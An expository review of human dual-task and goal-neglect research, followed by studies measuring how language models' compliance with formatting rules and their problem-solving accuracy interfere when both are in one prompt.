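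A network could be built to report either a colour or a word, by speaking or typing. If it has one internal code for colours and one for words, each connected to both outputs, then asking it to say the colour and type the word activates both codes and both outputs, with nothing to specify which code goes with which output. Separate codes for each of the four pairings would remove the confusion and let the tasks run in parallel, but learning would be slower because the network would have to learn each pairing from scratch. Ordinary training tends to produce shared codes when tasks have a common structure.

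*Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) reports simulations of a small network with 100 units in its middle layer. The more the tasks overlap, the fewer the network can run at once. Researchers had already used the same design to simulate many findings about human performance. The simulations show that a severe limit on multitasking can arise without a shared resource running out, but not that the human limit arises this way. If it does, how much a second task impairs performance should depend mainly on what it has in common with the first, and a hard task with little overlap might interfere less than an easy one with a lot.

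### Producing random sequences under load

Most dual-task experiments measure how quickly or accurately people answer. Random generation comes closer to testing whether people follow a rule about how they produce answers. Participants press keys or say numbers in time with a metronome and try to keep the order random. This rule applies to every response, the experimenter can check it from the output, and participants who break it can still give the next response. The rule is hard to follow because people habitually slip into familiar runs.

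Baddeley, Emslie and colleagues (1998), in *Random generation and the executive control of working memory*, asked people to press keys at random while doing other tasks. Remembering a list of items made the key presses less random, and longer lists had a larger effect. Simple counting had no effect. Naming members of a category and generating random digits aloud both reduced randomness substantially, and a test of fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) reduced it most. Repeatedly switching between categories also interfered, even though the switches were predictable and there was little to remember, so storage alone cannot explain the effect.

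*The Central Executive Component of Working Memory* (Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie, 1992) reports how much less random people's key presses became when they did a second task at the same time. The measure was redundancy, which is 0% if every possible pair of successive keys occurs equally often and 100% if a person only ever produces one pair. Redundancy rose by about 6 points when people also said random numbers, and by 8 when they named as many members of a category as possible. Tripling the speed of the key presses had raised it by only about 3. The 14 participants still named almost as many items as they did without the keys (28.5 per category, against 30.3), so they kept up the task that had a visible product while their key presses became less random.

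However, a harder second task did not always make people worse at following the rule. In another experiment in the report, 12 people pressed keys at random while reading passages at three levels of difficulty. Redundancy was 19% without reading, 24% with the easy and middle passages, and 23% with the difficult ones. People did give more wrong answers about the difficult passages. Results were similar when people listened to passages. The studies were small, but a distinction in Navon and Gopher between what a task demands and what a person supplies could explain the results. Readers may have given the difficult passages no more effort than the easy ones and understood less. A harder problem takes resources away from following a rule only if the person puts more into the problem.

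Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie also tried to protect the random task by repeatedly telling participants that it came first. Participants tapped a foot switch at random intervals of one to five seconds while taking 15 mental tests. They still paused too long between taps, particularly during tests that others had rated as needing more concentration (a correlation of 0.75). None of the test scores dropped significantly, so the instruction evidently did little to shift effort from the tests to the tapping.

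People also find it harder to be random when they must follow an extra rule about their output. Towse and Valentine (1997), in *Random generation of numbers*, report that randomness declined both when people held items in memory and when they had to avoid certain numbers. This loss does not seem to come from switching attention between tasks. If it did, one random sequence should improve when the other lapses, but Dirnberger (2010), in *Response selection in dual task paradigms*, found no such pattern. Dirnberger suggests that the loss may arise each time a person selects a response, which fits a bottleneck better than a freely divisible pool of attention.

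### How far practice removes the cost

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, set out to show that the limit on choosing responses disappears with practice and so isn't permanent. Participants said "one", "two" or "three" for a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to match the position of a circle on a screen. The experimenters told them to treat the tasks equally, let them respond in any order, and paid them for speed and accuracy in both.

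In the first session that combined the tasks, people took 121 milliseconds longer to speak and 46 milliseconds longer to press the key than when they did each task alone. Three sessions later, after about 2,000 trials of each task, the differences were 11 and 4 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the early slowdown came from having to be ready for both tasks. When only one signal appeared but people had to be ready for either, they were already 51 milliseconds slower to speak than in blocks with a single task. Pashler had warned that preparing for two sets of instructions impairs performance even before the second task arrives.

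Schumacher and colleagues then tested the same people under the usual instructions, which gave the spoken response priority and required it to come first. The interference came back. As the gap between the signals fell from a second to 50 milliseconds, responses to the circle became much slower, and their error rate rose from 2.6% to 12%. The participants had just shown they could do both tasks together with almost no interference, so at least part of this delay came from obeying the instruction about order.

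Defenders of the bottleneck replied that people might have finished choosing the key before they began to choose the word, since pressing the key took about 280 milliseconds and speaking about 450. They added that matching a key to a position might be so natural that it requires no real choice. Schumacher and colleagues therefore trained 11 new people with scrambled pairings of positions and keys, which made the two tasks equally slow. After six sessions, five of the 11 were almost as fast doing both tasks at once as doing each alone, two were moderately slower and four were still much slower.

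The five successful participants responded on average 14 milliseconds slower when they did the two tasks together than when they did each alone. If both tasks had reached a bottleneck at the same moment, one would have had to wait while the response for the other was chosen. The average delay across the two tasks would then be half the length of that choosing stage, so the stage could have lasted only about 28 milliseconds, which seems too short for choosing among several responses. But two tasks that take the same total time may still reach that stage at different moments, in which case a bottleneck could exist without causing any delay.

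The four people with a lot of interference between the tasks are just as hard to interpret. Schumacher and colleagues believe these four cautiously chose to do one task after the other. But they were also slow when they did each task alone, and across all 11 people, slowness on single tasks correlated strongly with interference (0.81). Perhaps these four had not yet learned the tasks well enough.

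More recent research has not settled what practice changes. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* argues that people learn to load the instructions for both tasks into working memory more efficiently at the start of each trial. It accepts that people may also learn to do more in parallel, but not that this explains all the findings. Navon and Gopher suggest using practice to test why two tasks interfere. If the tasks together demand too much, practising each separately should help, because each will then demand less. If the tasks conflict with each other, people need to practise them together.

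### Telling a limit from a choice

When someone performs worse under load, we can't tell from the drop alone whether they could have avoided it. Suppose someone scores 90 on a set of problems and, on separate easy work, keeps a rule 90% of the time. When they have to keep the rule while solving the problems, they score 80 on the problems and keep the rule 50% of the time. The experimenter then offers them more money for keeping the rule.

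| Problem score after the offer | Rule-keeping after the offer | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85% | The person could have kept the rule before, and had put too little effort into it |
| 55 | 85% | Keeping the rule takes something that the problems also need |
| 80 | 50% | The offer did not change how the person divided their effort |

In the first case, the person was inside the trade-off curve and broke the rule because of how much effort they chose to make and where they chose to put it, though not necessarily consciously. The second case looks like a capacity limit, but a rule that obstructs the solution would produce the same trade-off in someone with capacity to spare. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a rule that doesn't interfere with the solution, or an unrelated load such as a list of digits.

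The case for a limit is strong if the exchange persists at several levels of pay, even when people are well rewarded for doing both tasks well and have practiced each one until they are fluent. The measurements also have to come from the resource-limited part of each task. In the telephone example, a listener could give up four units without missing any more words, so a test with easy problems might find no limit even where one exists.

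The third case leaves both explanations open. The foot-tapping experiment had roughly this outcome, since telling people to put the tapping first did not protect it. People may also break a rule because they don't think of it when it applies, as in goal neglect, and a larger reward will not necessarily make them think of it.

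## Rules that people remember but do not act on

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) named the failure to act on a known rule "goal neglect" and linked it to the brain's frontal lobes, which help to control behaviour. Extreme cases can occur after damage to these lobes. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on, and a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without moving. Baddeley and colleagues, whose 1992 report contains an earlier account of the goal neglect experiments, also recall a patient who was given scissors and string and asked not to cut yet. The patient began cutting at once, and carried on while saying "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

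### The letter-monitoring task

To study goal neglect in healthy people, the researchers needed a task that produced it often. A trial of their letter-monitoring task takes about six seconds:

1. The words "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT" appear on a screen.
2. Ten pairs of characters flash up one after another, at 0.4 seconds per pair. Some pairs are letters and others are numbers. The person reads aloud the letters on the side they are watching and ignores everything else.
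3. A plus or minus sign appears in the middle for 0.2 seconds. Plus means watch the right side from now on, and minus means watch the left.
4. Three more pairs follow, the last two of which are letters.

The sign requires a switch to the other side in half of the trials, so a person who ignored it would still get the rest right. Baddeley and colleagues therefore scored the trials in groups of four, two with a switch and two without. To pass a group, a person had to get at least one trial of each kind right.

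The experimenters tested 90 adults aged 29 to 47. Before the test, everyone had to say what the two signs meant, and sheets of paper with the words PLUS and MINUS stayed on the table, each on its own side. In the first 12 trials, 73 people passed at least two of the three groups. Fifteen passed none, and 14 of these stayed on the side where they had started. When the experimenters asked for the rule again, all 15 stated it correctly.

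People who missed the rule at the start seldom picked it up on their own. Sixty of the 90 passed the first group of trials and 14 more passed the second, but only one of the remaining 16 passed the third. Those who had begun to follow the rule rarely stopped.

Prompting helped some people follow the rule. The experimenters had everyone repeat it, and after each trial they also asked half of the people which sign they had seen and which side they had watched. Seven of the 15 then started to follow the rule and kept following it. In another experiment, with 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenters eventually pointed out every error, and everyone then managed the task, so they were able to follow the rule. People often show surprise and embarrassment when they recall the rule they have just neglected (Biondo, 2018, *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and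 task structure*).

Neglect was more common among people who scored low on a test of fluid intelligence. The correlation was 0.38 in the younger group and 0.54 in the older one. Five of seven patients with frontal damage also failed all three groups of trials.

### Complicated instructions and demanding moments

People might neglect a rule because the instructions gave them too much to organise, or because they had too much to do when the rule applied. Baddeley and colleagues found some evidence for the first possibility when they gave 38 people the extra task of pressing a key whenever a dot appeared above or below the letters. Half heard about the dots before the letter rules and half heard about them afterwards. Everyone then did the same two tasks. In the first 12 trials, people who had heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.2 of the early dots, compared with 6.6 for those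 who had heard about them last. Everyone could describe the dot rule. However, the groups were small, and the order of the instructions did not affect neglect of the plus and minus signs.

*Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes experiments from 2008 in which John Duncan and colleagues separated the two possibilities more thoroughly. In one experiment, people saw pairs of digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the two shapes matched in colour or in form, but not both, people had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, they had to do nothing. One group learned only these rules. Another group also learned and practised a rule to add up any digits shown without shapes and say the total. The experimenters then told the second group that no such digits would appear in the main test, and none did.

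Both groups therefore did the same task, but the group with the fuller instructions was much more likely to neglect a rule. They typically pressed a key when the shapes matched in both respects, as though they matched in only one, and could often still state the correct rule afterwards. Making one part of a task more demanding while people were doing it did not increase neglect of another part. Neglect therefore differs from ordinary dual-task interference, which depends closely on what people are doing at the time.

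Duncan and colleagues explained this by proposing that people turn instructions into a mental structure called a task model. When the instructions contain a lot, the rules compete for the model's limited capacity, and some end up too weak to guide behaviour. Roberts and Anderson found in *Task structure complexity and goal neglect in typically developing children* that extra instructions increased neglect in children too. Older children did better, but differences in fluid intelligence accounted for almost all of that advantage.

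Bhandari and Duncan later revised the explanation. They gave 32 adults tasks with two parts, for example one with pictures of vehicles and one with pictures of books. In each part, people had to touch a box that contained a lower-case letter. On a quarter of the trials, a dot under the box meant they should touch the dot instead. The experimenters then added rules about which of several pictures to use. People were more likely to neglect the dot when the extra rules belonged to the same part of the task, but not when they belonged to the other part. The total number of rules therefore matters less than whether people can separate the ones they need now from the rest. In the 2008 experiment, the unused rule concerned the same kind of digit pairs as the other rules, which may be why people could not set it aside.

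Bhandari and Duncan also found that neglect developed over the first few trials and then stabilised, as people turned the instructions into a way of doing the task. People could still recite the rule after that process even if they no longer acted on it.

The 2008 finding about the demands of the moment may not hold everywhere. Biondo retested it with a new task and got mixed results, which suggested that such demands can increase neglect of a rule when they occur close to the event that calls for it.

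### Keeping a goal active

Other researchers attribute neglect to momentary lapses, in which people stop acting on a goal they had been following. Kane and Engle studied this in 2003 with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word, by varying how often the word and the ink matched. If the word "green" appears in green ink, reading the word gives the right answer, so people can drift into reading without making an error. The lapse shows only at the next mismatch.

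Biondo summarises five experiments on the Stroop task, in which people must name the ink colour of a word and ignore what the word says. When most words matched their ink, people with a lower working memory capacity neglected this goal more. When matches were rare, capacity predicted only how fast people answered, presumably because almost every word reminded them of the goal. Morey et al. found a similar pattern in *Goal-neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity*, and concluded that capacity is related to Stroop interference mainly because people differ in how well they keep a goal active.

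*The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* discusses a broader proposal that the ability to keep goals active is common to the various executive functions. If a goal is inactive, habit takes over. Someone who reads the word in the Stroop task may therefore seem unable to inhibit reading when nothing prompted them to try.

A rule that never became part of someone's task model should cause errors from the start, whereas lapses in applying a known rule can happen at any point. Biondo analysed when errors occurred in two tasks and found signs of both. Early neglect looked more like a faulty task model, and later neglect more like a failure to keep monitoring. In further experiments, people made more errors overall, and more late in the task, when they had practised longer and rarely had occasion to use the rule.

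### Remembering to act later

The plus or minus sign requires people who are busy with something else to apply a rule they heard earlier. Research on prospective memory examines this situation. In the standard experiment, which Einstein and McDaniel devised, people work on an absorbing task and must do something extra when a particular event occurs. *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* compares this to remembering to feed the dog when you get home from work.

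On one view, people remember to act on an intention only if they give it some attention all along. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* describes a 2003 experiment in which Smith asked people to decide whether strings of letters were words, and to press a special key if any of six targets appeared. People with this extra intention decided considerably more slowly than people without it, and those who slowed down most were the best at remembering the key. Researchers usually attribute the slowing to monitoring, which means keeping the intention in mind and checking for targets, though not necessarily consciously.

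McDaniel and Einstein proposed in 2000 that people can also remember without monitoring, because a cue can bring the intention back when it appears. Someone who passes a grocery shop on the way home may suddenly remember to buy food. Consistent with this, people sometimes remember without any slowing beforehand. *Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance* lists three conditions in which the slowing can disappear: when the cue stands out, when it is closely related to the main task, and when the main task already directs attention to it. The signs in the letter-monitoring task did not stand out much, since they appeared in the middle of a rapid stream and as briefly as the letters and numbers.

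Monitoring takes more attention than waiting for a cue, so load should affect it more. When Harrison and colleagues encouraged people to rely on the cue, a moderately demanding second task did not impair their prospective memory, but generating random numbers did. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* cites this as evidence that even retrieval by a cue needs some attention.

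Slowing is only an indirect sign of monitoring, because people might slow down to be careful, and careful people might also remember better. *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory* (Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock, 2022) therefore used eye movements as a more direct measure. Participants searched among arrows while also having to recognise particular pictures of faces and scenes.

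It remains unclear whether goal neglect and failures of prospective memory involve different abilities. Biondo compared them directly, with largely inconclusive results.

### Trying not to think of something

Rules that forbid a thought create an additional problem, because people have to know what they are avoiding. According to psychologist Daniel Wegner's 1994 ironic process theory, people suppress a thought by deliberately searching for something else to think about, which takes effort, while an automatic process checks for the unwanted thought with very little effort. Normally the search keeps the mind on other things. Under mental load, the search falters but the checking continues, so the unwanted thought may come to mind more readily than if the person had been trying to think of it.

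Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested this by combining 31 studies that compared people who tried to suppress a thought with people who tried to concentrate on it. They measured the difference in how often the thought occurred, or how easily it came to mind, as

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{suppress}} - M_{\text{concentrate}}}{SD}$$

where each $M$ is a group's average and $SD$ is the spread of scores within the groups. Without load, $d$ was −1.38, so suppression worked well. Under load, such as remembering a string of digits, $d$ was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.61. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who was suppressing the thought under load had more of it than about 63% of the people who were trying to concentrate on it.

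This comparison may exaggerate how badly suppression fails, because load also makes it harder to concentrate. If people trying to keep a thought in mind lose it, the suppressing group can score higher by comparison without thinking about it any more than usual. Wang and colleagues also point out that the studies that found an ironic effect under load used indirect measures, such as word association under time pressure, rather than people's own reports of their thoughts.

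Wegner's theory also predicts a rebound, in which the thought returns more strongly once people stop suppressing it. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate rebound. Wang and colleagues found a small one ($d$ = 0.19), but it was not distinguishable from zero after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish small studies with striking results.

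Suppression can even weaken a memory. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* reviews experiments in which people saw a reminder and tried to keep the associated memory out of mind. Across 120 studies, they later recalled about 6% less of what they had suppressed. The ironic effect is therefore a risk of suppressing thoughts under load, and the evidence doesn't show that forbidding a thought generally makes people think it.

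### Four ways a rule can fail

These experiments suggest four ways in which someone who has heard a rule can fail to follow it.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | The person never takes in the rule, or learns the words without building the rule into how they do the task | They cannot state the rule, or they break it in the same way from the first trials onwards |
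| Not active | The person has been following the rule, but it stops influencing their work | Lapses come and go, and are rarer when the task keeps exercising the rule |
| Not triggered | The event that calls for the rule occurs but does not bring it to mind | Failures become rarer when the cue stands out more |
| Overridden | The rule is influencing the person, but a habit or another goal prevails | They mention the rule while breaking it, or correct themselves at once |

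A rule can take effect either because it is already active or because a cue triggers it. Let $e$ be the probability that the person has encoded the rule, $a$ the probability that it is active when needed, $t$ the probability that the cue triggers it if it is not, and $o$ the probability that something overrides it. Treating each of these as a separate step, the probability that the person keeps the rule is

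$$P = e\,[a + (1-a)\,t]\,(1-o)$$

Suppose $e$ = 0.95, $a$ = 0.5, $t$ = 0.6 and $o$ = 0.1. The person then follows the rule 68% of the time. If load reduces $a$ to 0.2, they follow it 58% of the time. With a more prominent cue that raises $t$ to 0.9, they follow it 81% of the time without load and 79% with it. The same load lowers compliance by 10 percentage points with the weaker cue and by less than 3 with the stronger one, so a small effect of load does not show that the person kept the rule active throughout.

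The four failures can be hard to tell apart in practice. A person who can state the rule may still not have encoded it in a form that guides action, which is how Duncan and colleagues explain goal neglect. The 15 people who ignored the signs for 12 trials could have had a faulty task model, or they could have encoded the rule correctly but the signs failed to trigger it.

Overriding is easier to recognise when people show that they have the rule in mind, as the patient with the scissors did. Quick corrections are another clue. In an experiment that Biondo describes, people had to look away from a target on a screen but sometimes looked at it by reflex. Their scores on tests of spatial memory and inhibition were related to the errors they failed to correct, but not to those they corrected. Someone who immediately looks away again was probably following the rule until the reflex briefly overrode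 it, while someone who keeps looking at the target may not have had the rule in mind at all.

People can also break a rule they remember because their mental capacity is limited. In Wegner's theory, a person under mental load still aims to avoid the unwanted thought but lacks the resources to do so. When a habit or unwanted thought overrides a rule for this reason, the person needs a different remedy than when they care more about something else.

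If people fail to act on a rule because another goal overrides it, stressing the rule's importance should help. *How important is importance for prospective memory?* reports that stressing importance usually does improve prospective memory, and in some studies also worsens performance on the main task. But people may also watch more closely for the chance to act on an intention they consider important, so the improvement does not prove that another goal had been overriding it.

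Reminders are just as ambiguous, because hearing a rule again can help someone build it into the task, reactivate it, or make it seem more important. Baddeley and colleagues tried a more specific prompt with half of the older people in their study, surrounding the plus or minus sign with large arrows pointing towards it instead of asking about the rule. If the only problem had been that the sign failed to trigger the rule, the arrows should have been enough. Performance rose somewhat with both the arrows and the questions, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show which failure had occurred.

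## Giving a language model a second task

An experimenter can apply the dual-task method to a language model by putting a rule and a problem in the same prompt and comparing the result with the model's performance when given only one of them. Instead of reaction times, the experimenter measures how often the model follows the rule and how often it answers correctly. Most of these experiments apply the rule to the main response rather than the reasoning trace, and some use models that write no separate trace. This makes them a better test of whether models have a shared limit at all than of why process rules fail.

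### Fifteen rules and some extra questions

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) started with 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 kinds of rule. Each prompt was a request for a piece of writing that followed a rule, such as an article entirely in capital letters. To add load, Mittal appended a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five arithmetic problems from GSM8K. A program then checked whether the whole response followed the rule. The experiment used over 8,000 prompts on three models: OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

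| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News summary | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

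Compliance fell in every condition. Mittal gives the range as 2 to 21%, and the drops in the table run from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. But compliance did not always fall further with more work. DeepSeek and Llama kept the rule more often with three arithmetic problems than with one, and o4-mini kept it more often with an arithmetic problem than with a trivia question. Chance could explain some of these exceptions. The 95% confidence interval for o4-mini's compliance with five problems runs from 53.7% to 79.6%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every response as independent even though the three runs reused the same 90 rule prompts.

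Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. With one arithmetic problem added, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 each for Llama and o4-mini. Compliance with a JSON format fell by 50 points for Llama but rose by 6 for o4-mini. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points for DeepSeek but did not fall for the others, and compliance with a ban on particular words did not fall for any model. Each figure rests on only 18 responses (six prompts, three runs), so Mittal treats the individual numbers as indicative and trusts the overall pattern more.

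Mittal explains the pattern by analogy with human prospective memory. The model has to apply a ban on commas at every word, whereas it can't act on an instruction to add a closing phrase until the end. Text length alone would produce the opposite pattern.

The failures suggest that some rules became ambiguous once a second task was added. Mittal read all 187 responses in which a model answered the added question correctly but broke a rule that it had kept without the question. In 44 of them, the required ending appeared in the middle of the response. One prompt told o4-mini to finish a rap song with "Peace!" and add no words after it. The model did so and then wrote the news summary underneath, which the checker counted as a failure. Many people would have read the instruction the same way. Other responses clearly broke the rule. DeepSeek was told to use no commas in its response. It avoided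 them while rewriting a sentence but then used two in the arithmetic.

Mittal describes most of the 187 failures as cases where the model followed a rule in the writing task but not in the added one. The compliance figures therefore mix real lapses with cases where the model took the rule to cover only the writing task. The second kind is especially likely when the rule requires a closing phrase, because any text after the writing breaks the rule.

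### What the reminder format changed

Mittal also tried a format meant to make the rule harder to miss. The prompt began with the rule, under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", then gave the question, and ended with a sentence telling the model to remember the formatting instructions. Compliance was between 90% and 100% for every model and every added task, often higher than with no added task. With five arithmetic problems added, Llama's compliance rose from 70.4% to 98.1%.

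Mittal credits the closing sentence, but the new format also restated the rule in plain words, gave it a heading and dropped the original task of writing an article. The model now only had to solve the problem, which left no doubt about which task the rule covered. With one arithmetic problem, the average response shrank from 624 tokens to 317.

Another experiment tested the effect of the closing sentence alone by comparing prompts with and without it. Each prompt kept a short writing task, with one, two, three or five rules, and included zero, one or three arithmetic problems. On average, the sentence raised the share of responses that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. These gains are far smaller than the 13 to 18 points from the full format.

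Mittal concludes that a reminder becomes unreliable as rules accumulate. With five rules, for example, the reminder lowered DeepSeek's compliance by 30 percentage points when the prompt included one arithmetic problem and raised it by 30 points when it included three. But each condition had only ten prompts, so a 30-point change represents three responses. That is too little data to show whether adding rules makes reminders fail or whether this reminder never had much effect. The effect of adding arithmetic also differed by model. As the number of problems rose from zero to three, compliance with all five rules fell from 55% to 32.5% for o4-mini and from 95% to 75% for Llama, and stayed at 65% for DeepSeek.

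### Loads that leave the main task alone

A cleaner test uses a second task that does not change what the first one requires. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured the longest row of identical items that a model could count exactly more than half the time. They then placed another task before the row and asked for both answers. Two control tasks, a grid puzzle with its answer already printed and a simple reading question, made the prompt about as long but needed little work. Dai and Fan measured every condition five times.

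When counting was its only task, Claude Sonnet 5 could count 95 items on average, and 85 to 88 with the controls. When it also had to follow a chain of links from one item to the next, its limit dropped to 63, although it followed the chain correctly every time. Applying a rule to a grid lowered its limit no more than the controls did, but it got the grid wrong about a third of the time, even though Dai and Fan had set the grid at 60% of the size it could handle alone. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the chain made little difference. The grid lowered its limit from 357 to 291, which was not reliably below the 324 it reached with the matched grid control.

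If the models drew on a single general pool, the chain and the grid should each have made both models worse at counting. Interference that depends on which tasks are paired fits shared representations better. Dai and Fan say only that their results don't separate a shared resource from other kinds of interference. They also warn about single measurements. A third task, applying a rule to a row, seemed to reduce counting performance by 36% and 28% in the two models when they measured it once, but the effect disappeared over five repeats.

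Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, found similarly uneven effects in five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Remembering three words left accuracy on maths word problems at about 88% but lowered it on analogies from 45.0% to 38.5%. No second task lowered accuracy by more than 6.5 points on average. A badly arranged prompt did much more harm to these models than extra work. Shuffling together the sentences of several maths problems, with no second task, lowered accuracy by 34.4 points.

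In another experiment, reported in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) placed sums between the words of sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked models who blended whom. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini were more likely to choose the plausible meaning, that the bartender blended the cocktail, when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them, though the two reasoning models still answered nearly everything correctly. Fourteen people showed the same tendency, but that was too few for a statistical test. For the other four models, having to solve the sums had no clear effect beyond that of having them in the sentence.

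### What a rule costs the answer

Following a rule should also interfere with solving the problem. In Mittal's experiment, a formatting rule barely changed accuracy on trivia but lowered it by 3 to 11 points on multiple-choice questions and single arithmetic problems. A much larger drop for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, is not a fair comparison because the first figure is for single problems without a rule and the second is for sets of three with one. There is no score for sets of three without a rule. The output limit of 2,048 tokens, which for o4-mini also has to cover its reasoning, may have cut some answers short as well.

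A rule can lower accuracy simply because it rules out the best way to solve the problem. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, designed a measure called SUSTAINSCORE to avoid this. They first collected the problems that a model solved with no rules. From each successful answer they derived five rules that the answer already met, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure. If the answer had 84 words and used simultaneous equations, for instance, the rules might ask for 84 words and simultaneous equations. They then gave the model the same problem with the rules attached:

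$$\text{SUSTAINSCORE} = \mathbb{E}\big[J_x(M(x \oplus C))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a problem that the model $M$ had solved, $C$ is the set of rules taken from its answer, and $\oplus$ joins $x$ and $C$ into one prompt. $J_x$ is 1 if the new answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. A model that still solved every problem with the rules added would score 100%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, keeping 91.4% of its successes across mathematics, code and questions that require combining several facts. Models with 32 to 72 billion parameters kept between 64.9% and 82.3%. Skill at following rules did not prevent losses. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, followed 90.9% of the rules on IFEval but kept only 50.8% of its successes in code.

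These scores overstate the damage that rules do. When Qi and colleagues reworded the maths problems at greater length without adding rules, six models kept 92.6% to 97.9% of their successes. On average, the six lost 5.4% of their successes to rewording and 10.6% to the rules, so about half of the loss comes with any change to the prompt. Some loss from rewording is expected because the test starts from successes only, and some of those will have depended on the exact wording. The checker also rejected some correct solutions because of their form, for example because they lacked units, and reasoning models often failed in this way.

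As the experimenters raised the number of required keywords from one to 16, accuracy fell over the first five and then levelled off, while the models still included over 94% of the keywords. This is surprising if each keyword uses part of a limited resource, because 16 should then lower accuracy noticeably more than five. The models also attended more to the rules in failed answers than in successful ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply lose track of a rule.

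### Easy problems and hard ones

On a simple capacity account, following a rule should hurt performance most on hard problems. Suppose a model has 100 units of some resource and following the rule takes 20. If an easy problem needs 30 units, the model has enough for both, but if a hard problem needs 95, it is 15 units short.

By contrast, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* reports that adding rules lowered correctness for 21 of the 23 models tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.9% to 31.7%, the worst case, and Qwen3-32B fell from 72.6% to 70.0%. For the four models with results broken down by source, the proportional loss was larger on GSM8K, the easiest source, than on AIME, the hardest.

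The capacity account is still consistent with this result if models stop following the rule when a problem is hard. A rule that a model ignores uses none of its capacity, and the models did break the rules more often on AIME. But limited capacity alone would not explain why models give up the rule before they give up accuracy, as the priority account claims they do. The finding is also limited, since it covers four models and only 60 AIME problems.

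In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found the pattern a capacity account predicts. Models solved problems either in prose or in a detailed JSON structure with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check.

| Model | Easy (GSM8K), prose | Easy, JSON | Hard (MATH level 5), prose | Hard, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 88.7% | 52.5% |
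| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 92.0% | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.0% | 62.3% | 34.3% |

The models seem to have kept to JSON even on hard problems, so they could not preserve their accuracy by dropping the format. This may explain why the result differs from the MathIF result.

Haiku lost accuracy mostly because nearly half of its JSON answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With four times the space, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. More space did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose answers had all fitted within the limit, and Fan takes its loss as evidence that formatting and reasoning compete for capacity. However, GPT-4o-mini scored almost as well in a lighter JSON format with a single field for reasoning (58.3%) as in prose (59.0%), so producing valid JSON was evidently not the difficulty. The detailed format may have lowered its accuracy by dictating how to set out the solution, which would make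 the format a rule that obstructs the work rather than an independent load. Sonnet's immunity is also in some doubt, because it scored 93% on a detailed-JSON test but only 60% and 63% in two later runs of the same test. Fan attributes the drop to the service that runs the model.

The effect of a required output format on accuracy varies by model. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Six open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points of accuracy on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points when no software forced their output into the format.

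### How far the trade-off curve fits

When *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* repeated the rules at the end of the trace, Qwen3-32B followed all of them on 59.3% of items instead of 43.8%, but its correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. That exchange fits a trade-off curve between the two tasks, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's result doesn't, because its correctness fell by 21.9 points while the average share of rules it followed rose by less than one point. The experimenters had also inserted "Wait" to prolong the trace before repeating the rules, which could itself have disturbed the answers.

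Telling models to prioritize the correct solution over the rules had little effect. When Qi and colleagues gave six models this instruction, the models kept an average of 89.9% of their successes, compared with 89.4% without it. The instruction may not have shifted any effort, just as people told to prioritize random foot-tapping still neglected it, or divided effort may not have been the problem. These experiments show that each task can interfere with the other, but none of them measures both scores at several levels of priority, so they do not trace a trade-off curve.

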